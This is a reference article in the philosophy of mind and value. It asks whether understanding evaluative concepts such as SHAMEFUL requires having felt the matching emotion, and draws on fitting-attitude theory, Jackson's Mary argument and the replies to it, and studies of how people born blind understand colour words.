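# Does understanding a value require having felt it? The knowledge argument and its analogues

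## What the question asks

Philosophers of mind and of value disagree about whether a person can fully understand a value without having felt the emotions that go with it. Two people might, for example, both use the word "friendship" correctly. Each can tell a friend from a business contact and knows that betraying a friend is worse than disappointing a stranger. One has had close friends since childhood. The other has never had a friend and learned the word from novels, films and other people's conversations. A listener might never notice the difference. Does the second person still fail to understand something about friendship, and if so, what?

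The same puzzle arises about danger for someone who has never felt fear, and about cruelty for someone who has never felt pain. It is modelled on the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colour. In this debate, "first-person experience" means being in a state oneself, rather than hearing about it or observing it in others. "What it is like", a phrase from Thomas Nagel, means how an experience feels.

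The puzzle concerns people who have never had the relevant experience. A more familiar failing is to know something without fully grasping it. Bourget, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, remarks that everyone knows life is short, though most of us arguably do not fully grasp it. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, uses an example from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. The ex-convict Jean steals an orphan's only money, knowing that it is wrong, but he grasps the wrongness only that night, when he lies awake in guilt and shame. Jean had presumably felt guilt before, but not yet about this theft, so his case differs from that of someone who has never felt guilt.

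### Value-laden concepts

To apply a value-laden (or evaluative) concept to a thing is to class it as good or bad in some way. Tappolet, in *Value and emotions*, illustrates this by comparing "admirable" with "bendable". An admirable person is good in at least one respect, and a more admirable person is better in that respect. "Admirable" therefore doesn't just mean "able to attract admiration", even though "bendable" does just mean "able to bend" and implies nothing about whether a bendable spoon is a good spoon. ADMIRABLE is thus a value-laden concept, unlike BENDABLE (philosophers write concepts in capitals).

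Philosophers call value concepts that carry almost no description thin, and the standard examples are GOOD and BAD. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. To call a man cruel is to describe something about how he treats others and also to condemn it. There is some doubt about whether the condemnation is part of the concept. R. M. Hare imagined a speaker who grants that something was cruel and adds that the cruelty made it fun. Tappolet answers that words whose evaluative character nobody disputes can be used in the same way. A wine can be too good to cook with, and GOOD is still evaluative. She adds that a dose of cruelty might improve a joke as a whole while remaining bad in itself. These replies seem enough to keep CRUEL as a thick concept.

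### The fitting-response account

Philosophers usually explain the link between such concepts and emotion with an account called neo-sentimentalism or the fitting-attitude theory, among other names. On this account, an act is shameful if and only if shame is an appropriate response to it, a person is admirable if and only if admiration is an appropriate response to them, and so on for the other values. *Values and Emotions* (Tappolet 2011) formulates the account as the claim that to judge that something has an evaluative property is to judge that some emotional response to it is appropriate.

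The word "appropriate" is needed because simpler versions fail. If being admirable were just a matter of attracting admiration, nobody could admire the wrong person, and people plainly do. Defining the funny as whatever amuses normal people in normal conditions fails too. *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that even normal people's amusement can be mistaken, and that someone who calls a joke funny is endorsing amusement at it, not predicting that people will laugh. Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, illustrates the idea with fear of dogs. Fear of a muscular doberman straining towards you is probably appropriate, but fear of a friendly dog that poses no danger is inappropriate, however strongly someone feels it.

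An emotion can also be inappropriate for reasons unrelated to the value. Many philosophers think a racist joke may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. For this reason Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, distinguishes whether an emotion is fitting, meaning that its object merits it, from whether it has moral or prudential worth. It also matters who feels the emotion. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* contrasts the awesome, which merits awe from anyone, with the shameful, which calls for shame only from the person who did the deed, or perhaps from those close to them.

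If this account is right, nobody can fully explain SHAMEFUL without mentioning shame. Deonna and Teroni (2021) go further in *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*. They take a value concept to be made up of the concept of an emotion and the concept of fittingness, and they investigate the idea that people build their value concepts from their first-person understanding of both. Someone who had never felt shame would then seem to lack something needed to form the concept SHAMEFUL. The fitting-response account requires a person who understands SHAMEFUL to have some idea of what shame is, but it does not settle the disputed question of whether that idea has to come from having felt shame or could come from a good description.

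How much an emotion could contribute to understanding a value depends on what emotions are. If admiring someone is just judging that they are admirable, then explaining our grasp of the concept ADMIRABLE through admiration is circular, since a person would already need the concept to feel the emotion. If an emotion is instead a raw sensation, like a tingle, there is nothing for it to fit, and it is hard to see how having it could teach anyone about value. Deonna and Teroni look for a view of emotion that avoids both problems. Other philosophers, including David Wiggins, accept the circle but consider it harmless. They think that we understand the concepts of the emotion and the value through each other, and that neither comes first.

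The account also fits some values better than others. The words "shameful" and "admirable" name the emotions they are tied to, shame and admiration. But Tappolet concedes that GENEROUS and COURAGEOUS seem to lack close ties to any emotion. FRIENDSHIP looks similar, since no single feeling is tied to it in the way shame is tied to the shameful.

### Having a concept and understanding it

Blaiklock distinguishes several things that "grasping a concept" can mean. Using a concept is thinking or speaking with it on some occasion, as when someone remarks that a meal is delightful. Possessing it is a state that continues between those occasions, although a person can lose it, as a former lawyer may forget all about torts. Acquiring it is the event or process of coming to possess or understand it.

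Blaiklock's example of the gap between possessing a concept and understanding it is torture. Someone who can reliably identify torture, and distinguish it from humane punishment or from suffering inflicted in self-defence, has the concept in at least a minimal sense. Reciting the dictionary definition is not enough if the person fails to recognise blatant cases. But understanding what torture is in a deeper sense perhaps requires having suffered it, or at least having imagined it very vividly. Blaiklock leaves open what this deeper understanding consists in, and allows that it may differ from one concept to another.

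*Grasping*, Boston University's description of a philosophical research project, gives a gentler example. Many Americans already believed that war was horrific, but watching film of the Vietnam War brought them closer to grasping it, though they had not been in the fighting. So even if understanding has a deeper level, people may be able to get nearer to it without undergoing the thing itself.

The question can also be about how a society creates a concept. People have sexually harassed one another for most of human history, but the concept SEXUAL HARASSMENT is only decades old. Emotion might be needed to create a concept but not to learn it afterwards. *Affective Disclosure of Value* (2020) argues that emotional experience gives people the kind of understanding that motivates them to create evaluative concepts. Blaiklock points out that such an argument is compatible with someone later learning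 the concept from others without ever having had the emotion.

Some philosophers tie emotion to possessing an evaluative concept at all, not only to understanding it more deeply. Oliver-Skuse (2017), in *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*, argues that to possess certain evaluative concepts, a person must be rationally compelled to form evaluative beliefs in response to certain emotions. Someone who has never been afraid might still meet this condition, if they are disposed so that fear would compel the relevant belief if they felt it.

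### Specific, general, strong and weak experientialism

Blaiklock calls the view that emotional experience is essential to understanding evaluative concepts "emotional experientialism", or experientialism for short. Versions of the view differ on which emotions a person needs and on what they lack without them.

Specific experientialists hold that understanding an evaluative concept requires having felt the particular emotion that goes with it, so someone who has never grieved must lack some understanding of GRIEVOUS. A single person who had never grieved but understood GRIEVOUS as well as any mourner would refute them. General experientialists hold only that a person needs emotional experience of some kind, so someone who has known fear and joy may be able to work out the concepts tied to other emotions. Refuting them would take a creature with no emotions that understood an evaluative concept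 as fully as we do.

The other distinction is between strong and weak experientialism. Strong experientialists hold that a person without the relevant experience does not have the concept at all. They would be wrong if someone without the experience could sort cases and draw inferences well enough to count as having the concept. Weak experientialists accept that such a person can have the concept, but hold that a certain fuller understanding of it requires the experience. Their view would be false if the person later felt the emotion and understood the concept no better.

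The two distinctions combine to give four possible positions, some easier to refute than others. A creature without emotions that understood value perfectly would refute all four. A person who lacks only one feeling is much weaker evidence against a general experientialist, because that person has other emotions to draw on. The position that is both weak and general is therefore the hardest to refute, and Blaiklock defends it.

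Specific experientialists also have to say which emotion belongs to which concept, which can be difficult. Blaiklock imagines that a housemate has again left your favourite mug half full of mouldy porridge. You are angry, but your anger could be a response to something enraging, very bad, rude or inconsiderate. If one emotion can correspond to several concepts, it is less clear which of them a person without anger would fail to understand. General experientialists do not need to match particular emotions to particular concepts.

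### Five abilities

Weak experientialists owe an account of what the fuller understanding is. Blaiklock calls this a major question for his own view, and without an answer to it almost any case could pass as support. What a person can have without the emotion he calls, following Peter Goldie, a "theoretical understanding": the grasp of a concept that descriptions, rules and inference can supply. To see how far that reaches, it helps to break understanding into things a person can do. Take a woman who has never felt shame, and the concept SHAMEFUL. Her understanding might include any of the following:

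- Applying the concept correctly. She picks out shameful acts, including kinds that nobody has described to her.
- Drawing the right inferences. From the fact that an act is shameful she concludes that it is bad in some respect, and that it calls for shame from the person who did it and not from a passer-by.
- Seeing why a response is fitting. She understands why shame suits the act, and does not merely know that it does. Blaiklock treats these as different achievements, and thinks that theoretical understanding can deliver only the knowledge that shame is appropriate.
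- Knowing what the experience is like. She knows how shame feels.
- Being moved by the value. The shamefulness of an act weighs with her when she decides what to do.

The list is this reference's own tool for comparing cases, not a theory that Blaiklock or the others put forward. Knowing what shame is like is the item that most obviously seems to require first-person experience. If "full understanding" included that knowledge by definition, experientialists would be right by definition too, so the more interesting issue is whether a person who lacks it also falls short on any other item. Application and inference are the easiest to test, because they show in what a person says and does. Seeing why a response is fitting is harder to test. Being moved may not be part of understanding at all, since a person could perhaps see clearly that an act was shameful and not care.

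### Why the question is separate from whether the mind is physical

Jackson devised the story of Mary to argue that the mind is not wholly physical, but the analogous stories about emotion need not have that target. Physicalists and their opponents can each be experientialists or not. Even if shame is nothing more than activity in the brain, it could be true that a person whose brain has never been active in that way cannot learn from a textbook what shame is like, or why it suits some acts and not others. And a person who had never felt shame might still learn all there is to know about the shameful from other people's descriptions, even if shame is non-physical.

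Kauppinen uses the Mary story in this more limited way, to separate knowing a fact from grasping it. Mary can know from her reading that a particular tomato is red without grasping that it is, and one can accept this without deciding what experiences are made of. Blaiklock likewise sets aside the metaphysics of value, including the old dispute over whether values are in objects or we project them onto objects from our emotions. Philosophers on both sides can ask whether someone who has never been ashamed understands what it is for an act to be shameful.

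## Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour

Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision. She knows which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the brain then makes the lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, does she learn anything?

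In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the paper that introduced Mary, Jackson (1982) found it obvious that she learns something when she first sees colour. He used the story against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. By "physical information" he meant what the physical, chemical and biological sciences provide, and whatever automatically comes with it. Mary already has all of this information about colour vision, so if she still learns something, there is more to know than physical information, and physicalism is false. Jackson defended this "knowledge argument" again in 1986 and later gave it up. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* puts the number of published papers on what Mary did or didn't know at more than a thousand.

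### The argument in steps

Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, sets the argument out with three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the black-and-white room, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. She learns something new when she leaves the room and sees red for the first time.
3. What she learns is a fact.
4. Therefore, not all facts are physical facts.

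Premise 1 is part of the story. Premise 2 is a judgement readers have to make for themselves. Premise 3 is needed because people can learn things other than facts. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill, and someone who gets to know a neighbour gains an acquaintance.

Crane thinks the argument is sound but that it doesn't refute physicalism. He takes a "fact" to be a truth that someone can know, and concludes that people can know some facts only if they have had certain experiences. Physicalists and their opponents can both accept this conclusion.

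Some critics object that Mary might see colours in dreams, or by pressing on her eyelids. It is easy to change the story to avoid this, for example by making her completely colour-blind until an operation cures her. Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, give her contact lenses that let her see only in black and white and that dissolve on her thirtieth birthday. This Mary can go to university, talk to people with normal vision and paint her own room in colours she can't see.

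For values, Mary's counterpart could be a scholar who has never felt shame but has read everything about it, from psychology and anthropology to confessions and novels. One day she does something that makes her ashamed. The parallel is imperfect because Mary gains an experience of the kind she was studying. The scholar learns how shame feels, but the concept SHAMEFUL applies to acts, not feelings. Anyone who claims that she now understands SHAMEFUL better has to explain how knowing the feeling helps her understand the acts. The fitting-response account suggests a link, since it explains shameful acts as those that merit shame.

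### Earlier versions

Philosophers had told similar stories before Jackson. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel would know what ammonia is made of and what it does to the lining of the nose. But he couldn't predict its smell, Broad wrote, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". In 1974 Nagel argued that we could know all the objective facts about a bat's sonar without knowing what it is like to perceive with it. In the same year as Jackson's paper, Howard Robinson described a deaf scientist who knows everything about the physical processes of hearing, but not what it is like to hear.

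Mary became more famous than any of them, with some reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that if a physicalist insists Broad's archangel would know the smell, the two sides are stuck. Mary, by contrast, leaves her room, and a physicalist who says she knew what red was like all along has to explain why she seems to find out. Her case also avoids the distracting question, raised by Nagel's bat, of how far human imagination can stretch.

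A less famous forerunner is closer to the question about values. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl borrowed two examples from the physicist Arthur Eddington: a person with no sense of humour who knows about the effects of jokes, and a Martian with no feelings of compassion or piety who observes a ceremony commemorating the armistice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Feigl supposed that the Martian could predict everything people would do and say at the ceremony, and held that it would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from familiarity with the feelings. Such a Martian could tell when people will call an occasion solemn, but Feigl's example doesn't settle whether it would also see why silence suits the occasion.

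### A new skill

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary changes when she sees red, but deny that she learns a fact. Nemirow holds that knowing what an experience is like is simply being able to imagine it. Lewis adds the abilities to remember and recognise it. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, breaks this "ability hypothesis" into steps. Knowing what seeing red is like is knowing how to imagine, remember and recognise the experience. Knowing how to do these things is just having certain abilities, which involves no factual knowledge. Therefore, knowing what seeing red is like involves no factual knowledge either. Physicalists can accept this, because Mary can gain a skill even if there are no non-physical facts for her to learn.

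Earl Conee replied with the case of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she hears that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes. Conee argues that until she does, she doesn't know what seeing it is like, so the ability is not enough for that knowledge. He also argues that the ability isn't necessary, because a person who couldn't imagine colours would still know what green is like while staring at something green.

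Brian Loar raised a different problem with how people reason using this knowledge. A person can think "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that". This thought has the form of a claim about how things are, and a skill can't be the "if" part of a sentence. Loar's objection seems more damaging than Martha's case, since Martha needs only a single act of imagination to gain the knowledge.

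On the ability hypothesis, the scholar of shame is like someone who has read a great deal about swimming but can't swim. She can't call shame to mind, so she can't imagine how she would feel if she had read a friend's diary. Lewis once listed such "imaginative experiments", by which people predict their own behaviour, among the abilities that Mary gains. Without them the scholar may be slower to judge new cases. But if she can reach the same verdicts by using rules and comparisons, she has the concept SHAMEFUL and lacks only one method of applying it. Lewis also thought it at least possible to have such abilities without having had the experience. His reply therefore supports only a modest kind of experientialism, on which feeling shame is the normal way to gain the skill.

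### Direct contact

Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance with red. Acquaintance, in his sense, is knowing a thing by being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for a quality means experiencing it. Someone who has never been to a city can know every fact about it and still not know the city. Similarly, Mary could know every truth about the experience of red before she has it. Michael Tye defended a version of this view in 2009.

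Grzankowski and Tye later argued that acquaintance alone is not enough. Suppose someone mislabelled the paint cans before Mary painted her room. When her lenses dissolve, she looks at a green wall and thinks that this is what it is like to see red. She is acquainted with green, but her thought is false. Or suppose she sees red but thinks nothing about it. She does not know what it is like to see red in either case. Grzankowski and Tye hold that to know this, she needs a true answer to the question "What is it like to see red?", based on her acquaintance with red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that "acquaintance" is sometimes just another word for experience. If that is all Conee means, his reply is that Mary has a new experience, which nobody denied.

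If we apply Conee's proposal to values, the scholar knows every truth about shame and the shameful and lacks only contact with the feeling. She is missing one of the five abilities, knowing what the experience is like, but so far we have no reason to think the other four are impaired. A weak experientialist could say that this contact is itself the fuller understanding of SHAMEFUL, but would then have to explain why contact with a feeling counts as understanding an act.

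### Marianna and the four slides

The mislabelled paint cans show that having an experience is different from knowing which experience it is. Nida-Rümelin's *What Mary Couldn't Know* builds a case around this difference. Marianna, like Mary, grows up without colour. Then, in a psychological experiment, the experimenters fill her house with walls and tables of every colour but don't tell her the colours' names. She sees no leaves, ripe tomatoes, landscape paintings or sky. The experimenters then show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide, and ask which of these colours normal people experience when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard how beautiful a summer sky is, and she finds the red slide especially beautiful, so she points to it.

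In one sense, Marianna believes that the sky looks blue, since that is what people have told her and what she would say. In another sense, she believes that it looks red, since she imagines it like the red slide. Nida-Rümelin calls the first belief nonphenomenal and the second phenomenal. When Marianna finally walks outside on a sunny day, she corrects the phenomenal belief.

Marianna thus makes in two steps the progress that Mary makes in one. Once she has seen colours, she can ask which of them the sky has, and can get the answer wrong. She then finds the answer by seeing the sky. This gives Nida-Rümelin a reply to Lewis, who had objected that learning what an experience is like doesn't seem to rule out any possibilities. Marianna had four possibilities in mind, and seeing the sky rules out three.

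The case also raises a problem for the view that people learn an emotion's value simply by feeling it. A person could feel shame for the first time and mistake it for embarrassment or fear of being caught. She would then have had the right experience without knowing what people mean by "shame". To identify the feeling, she would need other people's descriptions of shame and of the situations that cause it, which is what theoretical understanding provides. However, it is harder to be in Marianna's position with an emotion than with a colour. Someone can look at a red table without learning anything about what else is red, whereas people are usually ashamed of something, and what they are ashamed of helps them identify the feeling.

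### A new way of thinking about an old fact

Most physicalists who write about Mary say that she comes to know something she already knew, but in a new way. Lois Lane can know that Superman flies without knowing that Clark Kent flies, though they are the same man. Similarly, these physicalists argue, Mary already knew all about the brain state that is the experience of red, and on her release she gains a new concept of it. They call this a phenomenal concept, one that a person can have only if she has had the experience.

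They disagree about what such concepts are. For Loar, the phenomenal concept of blue is an ability to recognise experiences of blue while having them. David Papineau once suggested that people think about an experience by recreating it in imagination, so that a faint copy of the experience of blue stands for experiences of blue. On either view, Mary couldn't have formed the concept in her room.

One objection is that two concepts of the same thing normally pick it out by different properties. "The morning star" picks out Venus by its being visible in the morning, and "the evening star" by its being visible in the evening. If Mary's new concept picks out her brain state by some further property, such as how the state feels, that property may itself be non-physical, and the physicalist still has the original problem. Loar answered that a phenomenal concept refers directly, without using any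 further property. His critics doubt that this explains how the felt quality is present to someone thinking about it.

In 2009, Derek Ball and Tye each denied that phenomenal concepts exist. They argued that a person can have a concept by belonging to a community that uses it, even if she knows little about what it applies to. Many people have the concept ELM without being able to tell an elm from a beech. Mary talks about the experience of red with people who have had it, so she has the concept too. Torin Alter replied in 2013 that Mary gains mastery of a concept she previously had only by relying on others.

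Ball and Alter's exchange closely resembles the dispute between strong and weak experientialists. Deonna and Teroni think the concept of shame is a component of SHAMEFUL. If they are right, and people can form the concept of shame only by feeling shame, then the scholar doesn't have the concept SHAMEFUL, as strong experientialists hold. If Ball is right, she has the concept because she shares a language with people who have felt shame. Alter's reply then leads to weak experientialism, since she has the concept but lacks mastery of it. The weak view seems more plausible here. The scholar can argue with other people about whether an act was shameful, and it is hard to see what they would be disagreeing about if she didn't have their concept.

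### Whether Mary learns anything

Daniel Dennett denies premise 2. In his version, Mary's captors try to trick her by greeting her with a blue banana. If she doesn't know what colours look like, she should mistake the blue for yellow. Dennett thinks she would spot the trick at once. She knows exactly what blue and yellow objects do to a brain, so she could check her own reactions, with a brain scanner if necessary, and conclude that she was seeing blue. He argues that people believe she would learn something because they underestimate how much someone who knew every physical fact would know. He later described a similar case involving a robot, RoboMary. Daniel Stoljar argues more cautiously that we are in a poor position to say what someone could work out from all the physical facts, because we don't know them all ourselves.

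Mary could spot the trick and still learn something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when she concludes that this must be blue, she has just acquired a set of new beliefs about experiences like the one she is having. If she had to acquire them, her earlier knowledge was incomplete. Dennett would need to show that she could have worked out what blue looks like while still in her room. Crane considers it coherent, but not at all plausible, to insist that Mary gains no knowledge.

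Most people outside philosophy side with Jackson. In a survey that Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner published in 2022, 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the result held across a range of demographic groups. So philosophers don't just pick up the intuition from one another. But the survey can't settle the dispute with Dennett, because the respondents may be making the mistake he describes. They were also judging whether Mary knows what an experience is like, and someone could think that she doesn't but that she still fully understands the concept RED.

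Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and was completely colour-blind, may have been the nearest thing to a real Mary. He was like Mary before her release, so we can't learn from his case what she would gain afterwards.

If Dennett is right, a good enough description of shame would leave the scholar missing nothing. His banana example supports this view when it comes to applying a concept. A well-informed scholar could probably tell when someone was only pretending to be ashamed, or when people were calling a harmless act shameful. But Dennett's Mary knows everything physical, and nobody who learns about friendship or shame from books has knowledge that complete. Even if complete knowledge would be enough, it doesn't follow that ordinary people's knowledge is.

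### Jackson changes his mind

When Jackson wrote about Mary in 1982, he was an epiphenomenalist, meaning he thought the felt qualities of experience were non-physical and had no effects on the physical world. This creates a problem for his story, because if the felt quality of red has no effects, it can't be what leads Mary to believe she has discovered something. By 1995 Jackson had concluded that nobody could know about such qualities, and that something must be wrong with his argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that in a world like ours one could in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough physical information, although it seems otherwise.

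To explain why it seems otherwise, Jackson turned to the view that to have an experience is to represent things as a certain way. On this view, when Mary first sees red, her experience represents a special, non-physical property. But nothing has that property, just as people can believe in fairies though none exist, so she learns nothing about the world from the experience. Crane objects that Jackson would have to treat every felt quality the same way, including pain, and it is barely credible that pain is an illusion.

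On Jackson's later view, the scholar who first feels shame would seem to discover something without gaining any information. Her shame represents what she did as shameful, which she could already have said in words. But Jackson allows that experience has its own way of representing things, so something about her has changed. Weak experientialists can accept his retraction and still claim that representing an act in this way is part of fully understanding SHAMEFUL. They would then have to explain what this adds, if not information.

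### What objective knowledge leaves out

Howell (2007) argues in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity* that Jackson should have aimed his argument at objective theories in general rather than at physicalism. Howell's Mary knows every objective fact about the world, meaning everything she could learn through her screens. She still gains some understanding when she sees red, so Howell concludes that no objective theory of the world can be complete. He counts a theory as objective only if it doesn't require a person to enter a particular state to fully understand states of that kind. Paul Churchland had pointed out that a Mary who knew everything about "ectoplasm", an imaginary non-physical stuff, would still not know what red is like. Churchland meant this as a criticism of Jackson, but Howell takes it to show that the argument works against any objective theory, physicalist or dualist.

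Howell also argues that the replies to Jackson ultimately depend on acquaintance. According to the ability hypothesis, Mary gains new abilities when she sees red. But before her release she can already imagine a brain that is seeing red and could recognise one if she saw it. The ability she gains must therefore be to imagine or recognise the experience from the inside, which depends on having had it. The reply from phenomenal concepts faces a similar problem. If Mary knew everything about these concepts while she was in her room, it is unclear what she learns by using one, and if she didn't, she can learn the rest only by having the experience. A defender of phenomenal concepts might reject this choice and say that Mary gains a new way of knowing even though there was nothing left for her to know. She could still gain it only by having the experience, which is enough for Howell's argument.

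Howell gives Mary a twin brother, Mark, who knows everything about the pancreas, including exactly what a chemical called xtose does to it, but has never taken any xtose. When a colleague slips some into his cereal, Mark's pancreas does what he has watched other people's do, and he learns nothing of interest. Undergoing a process doesn't always teach a person something about it.

The twins help frame the question about values. Is the scholar who first feels shame in Mary's position or in Mark's? She seems to be in Mary's with respect to shame itself, because there is something it is like to be ashamed. Her position is less obvious with respect to the shamefulness of acts, because Howell's argument concerns the understanding of experiences, and an act can be shameful even if nobody ever feels anything about it. To extend his conclusion from shame to SHAMEFUL, an experientialist would need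 a further premise, such as that nobody can see why shame fits an act without fully understanding shame.

### Pain as evidence that pain is bad

*Acquaintance, knowledge, and value* (Atiq 2021) connects feeling to value more directly. Atiq holds that being acquainted with a quality such as redness or pain is itself a kind of knowledge, not just a source of knowledge about facts. One of his arguments is that acquaintance gives people evidence for their beliefs, as knowledge usually does. If you know that Sam committed a hit-and-run, you have good evidence that he committed a felony. Similarly, on Atiq's view, a person's evidence that pain is bad is the pain itself, not a statement about it.

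Atiq supports this by comparing how people defend different beliefs. Someone who believes a shirt is green can justify her belief by saying she sees that it is green. If she defends her belief that pain is bad by saying she feels that it is bad, she seems only to be giving an opinion. He connects this with psychological research on "moral dumbfounding", in which people struggle to justify their basic moral convictions. He suggests that they can't put their evidence into words because it is something they feel.

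The research gives Atiq limited support. He acknowledges that it deals with conduct that isn't obviously harmful, and he knows of no study on beliefs like "pain is bad". People may also be unable to justify that belief because it is so basic that nobody has ever asked them to. Someone who had never been in pain could still have evidence that it is bad from what other people do and say.

Even so, Atiq's proposal suggests what acquaintance might add to understanding besides knowledge of how an experience feels. A person in pain is directly aware of what makes it sensible to want the pain to stop, so she seems to see why that response is fitting, not merely to know that it makes sense. This works well for pain because the bad thing is itself a sensation. It is harder to apply to SHAMEFUL, since someone who feels shame is acquainted with a feeling and not with the shamefulness of what she did.

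Atiq also thinks that some of this knowledge lasts only as long as the experience. When Mary goes back to her room, she can still remember and recognise red, but she no longer knows it as fully as when she was looking at it. If pain is similar, people who are not currently in pain don't fully know it, even if they have felt it before. The difference between someone who has felt pain in the past and someone who never has would then be smaller than experientialists usually assume.

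Atiq uses the same idea to explain why people often describe indifference to suffering as a kind of ignorance. Someone whose brain was directly connected to a sufferer's brain, so that she felt the very same pain and the same urge to escape it, couldn't help wanting to relieve it. An indifferent person lacks this knowledge of the other's suffering, however many facts he knows about it. If Atiq is right, anyone who knows about suffering in this way is moved by it. But nobody has such a connection, and by his own account even compassion is an imperfect substitute for one. Kind people lack this knowledge of others' pain just as indifferent people do, so the lack of it can't by itself explain why some people care and others don't.

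## People born blind and the meaning of colour words

Like the imaginary Mary, people born blind learn colour words without having seen a colour. The philosopher John Locke thought they could not learn what the words mean. He reasoned that a blind person might hear that marigolds are yellow and repeat it correctly while believing that "yellow" describes how marigolds feel to the touch.

Colour is not a value, but Locke's claim about colour words has the same form as specific experientialism. He held that people need a particular kind of experience to understand a particular group of words. Psychologists can test this for colour by comparing blind and sighted people, and the simplest version already fails for young children. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect them. Blind adults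 also understand fine distinctions between words for seeing. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites evidence that they distinguish staring, which is prolonged and intense, from peeking, which is brief.

### Which colours are alike

In 1975 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper gave six adults born blind and 14 sighted adults nine colour names and asked them to judge how similar the colours in each pair were. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling turns such judgements into a map, with names judged similar close together. The sighted adults' map was a circle, with the colours in the order of the spectrum. The blind adults' map had only two clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool.

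Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, ran a similar test with 48 students, of whom 16 had been blind since infancy, 16 had lost their sight at around 15, and 16 could see. This time the students blind since infancy also produced a circle, swapping only gold with yellow and purple with violet. But they agreed with one another much less than the sighted students did. The map accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' rankings, 72% for those who had lost their sight later, and 44% for those blind since infancy. In this last group, it accounted for 83% of the variation in one student's rankings and 8% in another's.

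Ten of the 16 students blind since infancy said they hadn't thought of a rainbow or colour wheel, yet their rankings produced as good a circle as those of the five who had. This suggests that they weren't simply relying on a memorised order of the rainbow. They said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Marmor points out that ordinary English contains many clues. People say "bluish green" but not "bluish yellow", so an attentive listener could work out that blue is next to green but not yellow.

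Later results were mixed. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found that all their totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. One participant, whose situation was closer to Mary's, could see but not see colours, and ranked the colour names roughly as people with normal vision do. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind “See” Colour*, again found an approximate circle among people born blind. It seems that people can learn the order of the colours from language, but not everyone does. In Marmor's study, both blind and sighted students came closer to their group's map if they had higher verbal intelligence scores, so the results may conflict partly because the studies had different participants.

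### What colour things are

Someone can know that orange is close to red without knowing what colour a flamingo is. Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The first two columns of figures below give the average correlation between one person's piles and those of the sighted group, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column is an index of how easily sighted people put their piles into words. It is higher when they use fewer words and choose the same ones.

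| Sorting by | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on animals' colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white and pigs and flamingos together as pink, but blind participants made no such piles. For shape, the hardest feature to describe, the difference between the groups was too small to be statistically significant. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering sighted people's descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

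Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear differs most in shape from the other two, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf, while 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla, the natural answer for someone reasoning from kinds. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55% said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so here inference was more accurate than sight.

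This explanation is more convincing for shape and texture than for colour. People may not often describe colours, even if colours are easy to describe, but Kim and colleagues know of no evidence that people talk about animals' colours less. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) note that people mention a thing's colour more often when it is unusual, such as the green of an unripe banana, so everyday conversation may be a poor guide to the usual colours of things. Kim and colleagues also can't rule out an explanation that goes back to Locke. A blind person who hears that something is round can connect the word with round things she has touched, but she can connect "white" only with other words, which may make it harder to remember.

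In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's similarity judgements differed more for birds and mammals than for places. Some of the difference between the groups may come from how much people know about animals in general. Sighted people in industrialised societies tend to compare animals by their looks, whereas experts rely more on behaviour and habitat. Researchers don't yet know whether blind and sighted ornithologists would agree more closely.

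Blind people may know an object's colour without making much use of it. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues describe an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, a person who has never felt shame might know that an act is shameful but give this little weight when comparing it with other acts.

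### Why things have the colours they have

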